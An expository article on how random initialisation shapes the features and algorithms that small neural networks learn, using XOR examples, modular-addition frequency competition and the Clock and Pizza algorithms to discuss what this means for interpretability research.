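# How the random seed shapes the features a neural network learns, and what this means for interpreting small networks

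## What a random seed changes, and when two networks count as the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of adjustments, the outputs are mostly right. The weights need starting values, which in practice people draw at random. So two researchers who use the same architecture, data and training recipe but different random draws end up with different weights. Their networks will usually score about equally well, but it is harder to tell whether they also work the same way inside. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a trained network compute, depends on the answer.

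A network's weights start out random so that its neurons can learn different things. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If two hidden neurons, meaning neurons that sit between the input and the output, start with the same bias and identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same value on every input. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to the error, then assigns both neurons the same correction at every step, so they stay identical throughout training and can do no more than a single neuron could. Random starting weights prevent this by making the neurons differ from the start, and which neuron ends up with which role can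 depend on the draw.

### What the seed fixes

A computer's random numbers normally come from a deterministic generator, and the seed is the number that starts it, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. The initial weights are random, often drawn from a bell curve around zero whose width depends on how many inputs a neuron has. The order of the training examples is random too. Many recipes also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping a picture left to right, and some use dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each step. One seed can control all of these sources, or each can have its own. "We trained with five seeds" is therefore an incomplete description unless the author says which sources changed. A run is one complete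 training from start to finish, and its initialisation is the set of random weights it starts from.

Even with every seed fixed, two runs can differ, because computers round numbers and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains, different models of chip split them differently, while variable memory delays can also change the order. Summers and Dinneen saw a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Setting a seed does not control this noise. In cuDNN, the low-level library they tested, a user can only switch it off, which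 reduces speed by roughly 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports fully repeatable predictions on an ordinary processor, but not on the specialised chips that most people train on.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier a hundred times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, changing only the initial weights. Accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but two such networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test pictures on average. When only hardware noise varied, the figure was 10.5%. It was 10.6% when they changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair, after three passes over the data, one network had 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%. Linear models, which have no hidden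 layer, showed no such instability, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to cause it. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, a one-bit change produced only about half as much disagreement as new initial weights did.

To find out when training settles on a solution, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy once, and trained both copies on with identical randomness. At the very start of training, changing a single weight sent the copies to different solutions, but only 0.5% of the way through, the same small disturbances had much less effect. Summers and Dinneen found that introducing randomness after 50 of 500 passes still produced nearly the full spread in accuracy. Both results can hold, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues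 disturbed the network only once. A shared initialisation therefore does not guarantee a shared result. Disagreement on test pictures is a coarse measure, though, and does not show whether particular features inside the network depend on the starting weights.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen) used pictures whose features included shape, texture and colour. Sometimes one neuron represents a feature, such as a neuron that is active only when the picture contains something red. Often a feature is spread across several neurons. A layer of neurons produces a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as "neuron 3 goes up while neuron 8 goes down". Redness may be that direction even if neither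 neuron means anything alone. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as two neurons that detect the left and right halves of a circle and feed a third that responds to whole circles.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, for instance bicycles and the letter Q. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two features are present, reading along the direction of either one gives 1 − ½ = ½, half the correct value. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely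 occur together. However, the first neuron helps represent all three features, so any label for it will be misleading.

### Different weights, same function

Some differences between runs mean nothing at all. A network with two hidden ReLU neurons and one output computes

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights, b₁ and b₂ the biases, and a₁ and a₂ the outgoing weights. Swap the two neurons, each with all its weights, and the two terms of the sum change places. The function is the same. Or choose a positive number c, multiply w₁ and b₁ by c, and divide a₁ by c. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, the two changes cancel on every input. With c = 3, the neuron's activity is three times as high as before and the network's output has not moved.

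Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call these two operations permutation and scaling. They apply to every hidden layer of a fully connected ReLU network. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, which is over 3.6 million for ten neurons, and each neuron also has a free scaling factor. If neuron 7 in one run matches neuron 2 in another, or is three times as active, the runs have still learned the same thing, so any comparison between them has to discount differences in order and scale first.

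Kwok and colleagues tested whether the variation between runs was only such reshuffling. They blended the weights of two diverged networks in varying proportions and measured how much the error rose. Then they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and blended the weights again. The rise in error was no smaller. They take this as evidence that the networks differ in function, but admit that a better matching method might have found an ordering theirs missed.

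Some cases are less clear. Grigsby and colleagues describe hidden symmetries, which only some networks have. For example, if no input ever activates a neuron, its incoming weights can change slightly without affecting the output. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) also consider neurons whose contributions to the output cancel or are zero. They added an unused neuron of this kind to a small network and increased its activity, which made the network's internal activity resemble that of a network computing a different function, without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) applied function-preserving changes to networks of 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, so such changes are also possible in larger networks.

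Judged by its function, such a network has learned nothing different, but a researcher who reads its activity will still find a feature there and may well report it. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, all versions of a network that compute the same function with the smallest total of squared weights can share a single internal geometry. This holds for every solution in their example. Weight decay, a common training penalty, pushes networks toward this minimum, but the theorem concerns only the minimum itself, and an ordinary training run may stop short of it.

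### Four levels of agreement

Once trivial differences are set aside, two runs can agree at four levels: their outputs on the training distribution (the kind of input they trained on), their outputs off it, the algorithm they use, and the specific features that the algorithm works with. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0, is simple enough to show all of this by hand. Each of these four networks solves it.

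| Network | Formula | Output at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Output at (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| B | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| C | 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| D | ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

A and B give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs at (½, ½). Training produces such pairs. Theiss and colleagues ran gradient descent from random starting weights and obtained six distinct two-neuron ReLU networks for XOR. These fall into two families that solve the task with different functions.

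Larger datasets leave the same kind of gap. If every triangle in the training pictures is red and every square is blue, a network that goes by colour and one that goes by shape will give the same answers until they are tested on something like a blue triangle. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures with two perfectly matched features, one feature always dominated, colour over shape and shape over texture, in both architectures they tried. The dominant feature was the one that was easier to read out of the untrained network. That looks like a regularity rather than luck, but they kept the weight initialisation fixed across experiments, so the results don't show what would happen with different initial weights.

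A and C give identical outputs on all non-negative inputs, including (½, ½). But A compares the inputs in both directions and adds the results, while C makes one comparison, doubles the result, and corrects by the plain difference. They are like two sorting programs that return the same list by different methods, so a description of how A works would be false of C.

B and D both count something, then subtract twice the excess over one, but B counts ones and D counts zeros. On the training inputs, the neuron B uses for the subtraction is active only when both inputs are on, while its counterpart in D is active only when both are off, and no swapping or rescaling turns one into the other. Researchers use the word universality for the claim that different runs learn the same thing. B and D fit the weak form of this claim (same general algorithm) but not the strong form (same specific features).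 Sharing a general algorithm also doesn't guarantee the same outputs everywhere. At (2, 2), well outside the training data, B gives −2 and D gives 0.

Researchers use numerical similarity scores to compare networks that are too large to write out. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each copy and layer, the team measured the distances between 1,000 test pictures in the network's internal activity, then checked how well these distances agreed between copies. They agreed closely in the first layers, but by the last layer the copies shared only 44% of the variance, about as little as when the team trained networks on entirely separate pictures of the same categories. The copies still shared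 88% of the variance in distances between whole categories, so most of the disagreement concerned individual pictures.

Reordering the neurons cannot explain that result, because the distances ignore order. Given what Theiss and colleagues built, the result also does not prove by itself that the copies compute different functions. Runs sometimes agree much better. *Visual perception of liquids* reports very similar activity across 100 networks that shared an architecture but had different initial weights and data order, with nearly identical activity in the first layer. The similarity score differs from the one Mehrer and colleagues used, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the finding is reason enough not to assume that seeds always matter much.

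### Kolen and Pollack's maps

Researchers reported in the early years of backpropagation that small networks are sensitive to their starting weights. In *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) studied a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which has nine weights including biases. They first trained it on XOR under 114 combinations of settings and recorded how often it had failed to learn after 50,000 passes through the four examples. Failures were rare when the starting weights lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but 5 to 50 percent of runs failed when the limit on the weights' size was set between 2 and 4.

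They then made maps by holding seven of the nine starting weights fixed and varying the other two over a grid of 200 by 200 points. They trained the network from each of the 40,000 points for up to 200 passes and shaded each point by how quickly the network learned. For the easier function OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, they also marked which solution each start led to, treating two networks as equivalent if all their weights had the same signs. As they zoomed in, the borders between solutions kept breaking up into finer structure, much like a fractal, and starting points arbitrarily close together could lead to different solutions.

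Kolen and Pollack counted 37 sign patterns out of a possible 512. That figure overstates the number of real solutions because it includes runs that had not converged, and because swapping the two hidden neurons can change the pattern without changing the function. They called the grouping an approximation and named the interchangeability of hidden neurons as one reason training can end in so many places.

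Kolen and Pollack thought initial conditions didn't matter to engineers, since anyone can copy a good set of weights once it exists. But they wanted scientists to specify their initial conditions precisely or file them in a public database. This makes a result repeatable but not general, because others can rebuild the same network without learning what another seed would have given. Mehrer and colleagues, writing for neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain, said that inferences should perhaps be based on groups of networks instead of single ones.

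An interpretability paper that analyzes one trained network has a sample of one. A researcher would find a neuron that detects "both inputs on" if the seed happened to produce network B, and one that detects "both inputs off" if it produced network D. Either finding would be correct, but no amount of further work on that one network would show which part of the finding comes from XOR and which from the seed.

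## How initial weights pick the winning feature: the case of modular addition

A network could solve XOR by counting either ones or zeros. Addition modulo a prime number offers many more alternatives, all equally good. It is also simple enough that researchers can use the equations of training to work out, from a neuron's initial weights, which alternative it will learn.

### Why any frequency will do

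Addition modulo p is addition on a clock face with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. You add the two numbers and subtract p if the result is p or more. With p = 23, the sum of 9 and 17 is 26, which becomes 3. There are 23 × 23 = 529 possible input pairs and 23 possible answers. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 23 entries in which the entry for that number is 1 and all the others are 0, so nothing in the input indicates that 10 comes after 9.

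One way to solve the task is to arrange the numbers on a circle, with each number x placed at kx/23 of a full turn for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps at 23 automatically because 23 steps make exactly k full turns. For example, when k = 5, the number 9 sits at 45/23 of a turn, which is the same place as 22/23, and the number 17 sits at 85/23, the same place as 16/23. The angles add up to 38/23, the same place as 15/23, which is the position of 3, the remainder when 9 + 17 is divided by 23.

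Each number x has coordinates cos(2πkx/23) and sin(2πkx/23), where k is the frequency, the number of full cycles the cosine makes over the possible inputs. A frequency of zero is useless because it puts every number at the same point. Every k from 1 to 22 works, but k and 23 − k give mirror images of the same arrangement, so there are 11 distinct frequencies, or (p − 1)/2 for any odd prime p.

All of these frequencies suit the task equally well. Suppose we rename every number x as 5x modulo 23. Each number gets a different new name because 23 is prime, and the addition table still holds because 5(x + y) = 5x + 5y. A cosine of frequency 1 in the new names is a cosine of frequency 5 in the old ones. So for any network that solves the task with frequency 1, there is an equally accurate network that solves it with frequency 5. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general result.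 For any non-zero frequencies we assign to the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network, some weights with those frequencies give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

Trained networks usually combine several frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), summarising earlier work, says the network gives each candidate answer c a score that adds up cos(2πk(x + y − c)/p) over a few values of k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1 alone and p = 23, the nearest wrong answers score 0.963, close to the correct answer's 1. Adding k = 5 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and the best wrong score to only 1.17, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle lie far apart on the other. Networks can combine frequencies using different algorithms, including two known as Clock and Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also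 checked that networks rely on their strongest frequencies, using p = 31. Keeping the strongest input frequencies preserved more test accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing them reduced accuracy more, in every seed and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14.

How much the choice of frequencies matters depends on how many the network uses. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 128 neurons by hand and, for a given number of frequencies, tried every possible subset of the 11 available. With a single frequency, cross-entropy loss averaged 1.64 with a standard deviation of only 0.02 between choices, so it hardly matters which one is used. With four frequencies, the loss averaged 0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so some sets of four work noticeably better than others. With all 11, the loss was practically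 zero.

### Eleven waves in one neuron

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a two-layer network with p = 23 and 512 hidden ReLU neurons on all 529 sums. Each neuron has a list θ of 23 input weights, one for each number, and uses it for both inputs. Given x and y, the neuron adds θ[x] and θ[y] and applies the ReLU. It also has a list ξ of 23 output weights, which determine how much its activity adds to the score of each answer. The network has no biases.

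After training, each list was very nearly a single cosine, and both lists of a neuron had the same frequency:

θ[j] = α·cos(2πkj/p + φ)

ξ[j] = β·cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

Here α and β are the magnitudes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, meaning how far each wave is shifted. Each neuron had its own frequency and phases. In every neuron, the output phase was twice the input phase, ψ = 2φ.

The doubling is easiest to see if we replace the ReLU with squaring, as He and colleagues do in their theory. Squaring cos A + cos B produces the term 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Since A = 2πkx/p + φ and B = 2πky/p + φ, their sum is 2πk(x + y)/p + 2φ. The neuron's activity therefore contains a wave in x + y, the quantity the network must compute, with a shift of 2φ. An output wave with the same shift then raises the score for the answer x + y.

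Each neuron also contributes terms unrelated to the right answer. Most of them depend on φ, so they cancel when many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread phases. In the ideal case that He and colleagues analyse, the only false peaks left are at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the peak at x + y unless x = y.

Before training, a neuron's input weights are 23 random numbers. A Fourier transform can rewrite any list of 23 numbers exactly as a constant plus 11 cosines, one for each frequency, each with its own magnitude and phase (1 + 11 × 2 = 23 numbers in total). The random input weights are therefore already a mixture of all 11 possible features, as are the random output weights, and training has to remove all but one.

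For each frequency in a neuron, four numbers describe the starting position: the input magnitude α, the output magnitude β, and the phases φ and ψ. In a fully trained neuron ψ = 2φ, so He and colleagues track the phase difference D = 2φ − ψ, which is an angle on a circle. The misalignment is the shorter distance around the circle from D to zero, which is the smaller of D and 2π − D. Their main text mistakenly uses "max" in this definition. With "max", a difference of 1 degree would count as 359, and the misalignment would be smallest at half a turn, where it should be largest. The lemma in their appendix correctly uses "min".

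### The growth equations

Early in training, and under assumptions that I will leave for the moment in the equations themselves, each frequency in each neuron changes as follows:

dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

The plus sign between 4β and α²/β in the last equation follows the derivation in He and colleagues' appendix, but their main text has a minus sign there.

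The equations follow when all the weights are tiny, because all 23 scores are then close to zero. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives every answer a probability of about 1/23, whatever the input. The error signal that reaches each neuron therefore hardly depends on the other neurons, so each neuron trains as if it were the only one.

Frequencies within a neuron don't affect each other. The push on the output weight for answer j is the neuron's total activity over the 23 pairs (x, y) that add up to j, minus the average over all answers. With squaring, the activity is θ[x]² + θ[y]² + 2θ[x]θ[y]. The first two terms have the same total for every j, so subtracting the average removes them. In the remaining term, 2θ[x]θ[y], every frequency in θ[x] is multiplied by every frequency in θ[y]. Summed over the 23 pairs, the products of matching frequencies give a wave of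 the same frequency, with height pα² and phase 2φ, while the products of different frequencies cancel exactly. Frequency 4 in the input weights therefore affects only frequency 4 in the output weights. The same cancellation applies when the output weights affect the input weights.

The effect of the push depends on D. If the new wave has the same phase as the existing one (D = 0), the push only makes the existing wave larger. When D is a quarter turn, cos D is zero and the push only shifts the phase. Beyond a quarter turn, cos D is negative, so the frequency's amplitude first shrinks while its phases turn towards alignment, and it has to grow back later.

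He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which the frequencies compete, though at this stage no frequency slows another's growth. One pulls ahead because larger frequencies grow faster relative to their size. The input magnitude α grows at a rate proportional to α·β, and the output magnitude β at a rate proportional to α², so a frequency twice as large in both layers grows four times as fast, or twice as fast relative to its size. An initial lead of 10% therefore widens, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would stay at 10%.

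Alignment speeds up too. Under the equations, the product α²·β·sin D stays constant. If both magnitudes start equal, α²·β has grown 14-fold by the time β doubles, so sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its starting value. A frequency that began 60 degrees out of alignment is then less than 4 degrees out.

He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest initial misalignment wins. With high probability, it soon dominates the others, within a time of order log p/(pκ), where κ is the starting magnitude. The misalignments are random angles between 0 and 180 degrees. Among 11 of them, the smallest is 15 degrees on average and the second smallest is 30, so the winner usually has a clear advantage. With ordinary random weights, the starting magnitudes also differ. He and colleagues found that a frequency's magnitude after 10,000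 steps was higher if it had started larger or better aligned. Their proof does not establish which frequency wins when one starts larger and another starts better aligned.

### A 10% head start

Suppose a frequency starts perfectly aligned, with magnitude κ in both layers. D stays at zero, so cos D = 1 throughout. The first two equations keep α² − 2β² constant, and its starting value is κ² − 2κ² = −κ². Hence α² = 2β² − κ², and the second equation becomes

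dβ/dt = p·(2β² − κ²).

To find how long β takes to reach a given size, we integrate dβ/(p(2β² − κ²)) from κ up to that size. The integral stays finite even when the upper limit is infinite:

t = ln(1 + √2)/(√2·pκ) ≈ 0.623/(pκ).

In theory, the magnitude becomes infinite at that moment. The time this takes is inversely proportional to κ, so a second aligned frequency that starts at 1.1κ in both layers reaches infinity about 9% sooner, at 0.567/(pκ). The table compares the two frequencies.

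| Time, in units of 1/(pκ) | Growth of the frequency that starts at 1.1κ | Growth of the frequency that starts at κ | Ratio of their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-fold | 1-fold | 1.1 |
| 0.329 | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2 |
| 0.521 | 10-fold | 4.9-fold | 2.2 |
| 0.562 | 100-fold | 8.2-fold | 13.4 |

Nearly all of the separation comes at the end of this time. After more than half of it, the larger frequency has only doubled, and its lead has grown from 10% to about 22%. When the larger frequency has grown to 100 times its starting size, it is about 13 times as large as the other. By the time it diverges, the smaller one is still less than nine times its starting size.

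The approximation fails before any weight becomes infinite. As the weights grow, the scores move away from zero and the network begins to give the right answers a higher probability. The error signal shrinks, and each neuron's training starts to depend on what the others already contribute. He and colleagues' bound on the approximation error contains the factor exp(8Mw³) − 1, where M is the number of neurons and no weight is larger than w. With 512 neurons, the exponent reaches 1 at w = 1/16, and by then the bound guarantees nothing. In one of their simulations the waves start with magnitude 0.02, so they reach this limit after growing roughly threefold, when a 10% lead has become about 35%. For the bound to cover the last row of the table, the starting magnitude would have to be below about 0.0006. The bound is a worst case, so the equations may hold for longer, but they are better at explaining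 how one frequency gets ahead than how the other ten disappear.

### How far the theory reaches

The derivation assumes neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, very small initial weights, a training set containing every possible sum, and infinitely small training steps. It covers only the early stage of training. The main experiment used ReLU neurons and an ordinary optimiser, so the theory describes a somewhat different network from the one that He and colleagues inspected.

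They give two reasons to think the difference is harmless. First, they swapped the trained ReLU network's activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the chance level for 23 answers, with the identity or the cube. The learned weights therefore depend on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which squaring also has. Second, ReLU neurons that each started with a single frequency kept it, apart from small amounts that leaked into its multiples. In their analysis, the leakage falls with the square of the multiple, so three times the original frequency receives about a ninth as much.

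Squaring makes training unstable because the few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. The same runaway growth that gives a neuron a single frequency can leave the network with too few useful neurons.

Leaving some of the sums out of training breaks the exact cancellation between frequencies. He and colleagues also trained a network on a random 75% of the pairs, with strong weight decay. The network first memorised its training examples. By then, early competition between frequencies had picked a leading one in each neuron, but the others remained. Weight decay then removed them, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose long after the network had fitted the training pairs, a delay known as grokking.

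He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to other operations with a similar structure in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, again with squaring, complete data and small scores. They prove that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single frequency or, for other operations, the counterpart of one. For modular addition, every non-zero frequency is equally likely, as the renaming argument would suggest, since random weights favour no frequency either.

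The frequencies have an even chance of winning because one-hot vectors contain all of them in equal strength. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network with squared activations learned addition modulo 20 from inputs built out of three cosines, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and it learned them in order from strongest to weakest. When the encoding is uneven like this, the seed has less influence on which frequency wins.

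Even with one-hot inputs, the seed mattered less in He and colleagues' main network than one might expect from the theory of a single neuron. Its 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies, as networks do when they are wide enough. A new seed would change which neuron has which frequency, but the network would still learn the same 11.

### When only a few frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied networks that keep only a few frequencies, so the seed affects which frequencies the whole network uses. They used p = 59, which allows 29 frequencies. The network represents each number by an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values. It joins the two inputs' embeddings end to end and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The team trained on 80% of the sums for 30,000 steps with a large weight decay of 0.5.

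Each frequency's signal is the sum of its squared Fourier magnitudes over the 128 embedding dimensions, with the Fourier transform taken along the 59 numbers. At the start of training, all 29 signals were of similar size. By the end, only three to five frequencies had a substantial signal, and the rest had fallen almost to zero.

Random weights give all frequencies similar initial signals. For independent, normally distributed values like those Ding and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the signal's squared magnitude across frequencies should be about 9% of the mean (1/√128), or about half that for the magnitude itself. The embeddings also started with a standard deviation of 1, much larger than the tiny weights He and colleagues assume, so the equations from He and colleagues don't apply here. Even so, a frequency's starting strength mattered.

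Ding and colleagues generated ten initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new random weights in the other layers and a new data split every time. How often a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. This is a strong relationship, but it concerns averages over 50 runs. If a frequency survives in 20 of 50 runs from the same embedding, the embedding alone doesn't determine whether it survives in any one run. The team noted that large initial signals made survival more likely but didn't guarantee it.

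A correlation also leaves the cause uncertain, because frequencies with a large initial signal might have survived because of some other advantage. To test this, the team took an initial embedding, scaled one frequency up or down while leaving the others unchanged, and transformed the result back into an embedding for training. The altered frequency survived in nearly 100% of runs when it was far stronger than the average of the others, but rarely when it was far weaker. Since only that frequency's signal had changed, the change must have caused the difference, either directly or through its effect on the early steps of training.

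However, the experiment proves only that large changes in initial strength can determine the outcome. It is less conclusive about natural differences of a few percent, where the other layers and the data split have more influence.

In another test, Ding and colleagues built embeddings with two strong frequencies and reduced all the others to a signal of 0.000001. The stronger of the two always survived, and the second survived more often the closer it was to the first in strength. But sometimes one of the reduced frequencies grew back. In He and colleagues' equations, a frequency grows only from its existing signal, so one that starts near zero should stay negligible early in training. Something those equations leave out, perhaps leakage between frequencies, must have supplied the new signal.

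The team also trained a network normally and noted its two strongest final frequencies. They then deleted everything except those two from the initial embedding and trained again. The network solved the task with just two circles and reached a low error sooner than the original had. When they kept only the strongest frequency, others grew back and the network ended up with four. When they instead kept one or two randomly chosen frequencies, it ended up with at least three. The two strongest final frequencies therefore had an advantage in the initial embedding that random frequencies lacked, although the team could identify them only after a complete training run.

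### Predicting the survivors

The early change in a frequency's signal also helps predict whether the frequency survives. Ding and colleagues measured how much each signal changed over the first few steps. Weight decay shrank all the signals, but those that shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy.

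The classifier's 83.8% accuracy may be no better than always guessing that a frequency will die. If four of 29 frequencies survive, that guess is right 86% of the time, so 83.8% is an improvement only if the classifier's data contained roughly equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors. The measurement at step 4 also reflects the other layers and the training data, so it is not a prediction from the initial embedding alone. A third candidate, how closely the embedding resembled a circle at a given frequency before training, gave inconclusive results.

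Interactions between frequencies make it harder to predict which ones will win. Ding and colleagues fitted a system of linear equations to the frequencies' signals over the first 1,000 steps, allowing each signal's rate of change to depend on all the others. The equations reproduced the curves well, with some pairs of frequencies supporting each other and others competing. Fitting equations to the curves afterwards doesn't establish what caused them, but the result suggests that the small-weight theory, in which each frequency develops independently, does not describe these networks.

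How many frequencies survive depends more on the set-up than on the luck of any single frequency. Over 100 random trials, the average number of circles rose with p and as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 dimensions. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed on unseen sums. Increasing weight decay gradually reduced the number of circles.

One such network should therefore contain a handful of circles, and a network trained from a new seed will probably contain different ones. There are 23,751 ways to choose four frequencies out of 29. If the four that survive training were a random choice, two networks trained from separate seeds would share no frequencies more than half the time.

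## When the seed changes the algorithm

Two networks can place the numbers on different circles and still use the same algorithm to add them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that the algorithm can differ too. They trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found two ways to compute the answer from two points on a circle. If changing the seed can switch a network from one to the other, runs can differ in their algorithms as well as their features.

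### Two ways to add on a circle

The networks were transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention step mixes the embeddings of its inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to give both inputs equal weight. In the two networks they examined most closely, the embedding of each number a was a point on a circle, E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is the frequency.

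They concluded that the standard transformer used the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier. It adds the two angles by means of the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

and gives each candidate answer c the score

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)).

Every term in the identities is a product of something from a and something from b. Attention can supply such products, because it multiplies embeddings by proportions that depend on the inputs. Fixed attention can't, and the second network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It starts by averaging the two points:

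(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2)·(cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half the angle the network needs. Pairs with the same answer share a line but may fall on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 0 + 1 and 30 + 30 both make 1 modulo 59, and with k = 1 their averages point in opposite directions. Absolute values get rid of the difference in sign, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles the angle. ReLU neurons can do this easily, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The result is

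Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor gives some correct answers low scores. On a circle with k = 1, the correct answer to 5 + 5 scores 1, but the correct answer to 5 + 34 scores only 0.027, because 5 and 34 are almost opposite each other and their average is close to the centre. The correct answer to 5 + 34 scores 0.999 on a circle with k = 2, so a Pizza network can compensate for low scores on one circle by using several. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of their Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4%, while the Clock network's was still 100%.

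They used two tests to sort networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to a small change in E_a with how it responds to the same change in E_b. An algorithm that begins by adding the embeddings responds identically to both, so its symmetricity is 1. In an algorithm that multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Symmetricity was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network.

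The second test, distance irrelevance, uses the correct answer's score for every pair (a, b). It divides the average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b by the standard deviation over all pairs. In the Pizza formula, the score depends only on this difference, so the ratio is 0. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, and Zhong and colleagues treat values below about 0.4 as typical of Pizza. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer a score of 1, so both standard deviations are zero and the ratio is undefined. A high value therefore reflects imperfections in a real Clock network. The real network's scores varied with a + b, and Zhong and colleagues could only guess why.

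### What came from the settings and what from the seed

Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α to see what determines which of the two algorithms a transformer learns. The rate sets the weighted mixture of fixed attention (α = 0) and normal attention (α = 1). They trained many networks, drawing α at random between 0 and 1 for each. Networks with a low rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. The switch happened at a higher rate in wider networks. They attribute this to extra width strengthening the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention.

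This trend is good evidence that hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, affect the algorithm. According to the paper's abstract, small changes in initialisation do too, but the main experiments can't separate the two effects because every run had both a new attention rate and new random weights. Another experiment hints that the seed has an effect. With normal attention and a width of 1,024, where one might expect Clock, the team obtained a clear Pizza "after several tries", but they don't report what the other tries produced.

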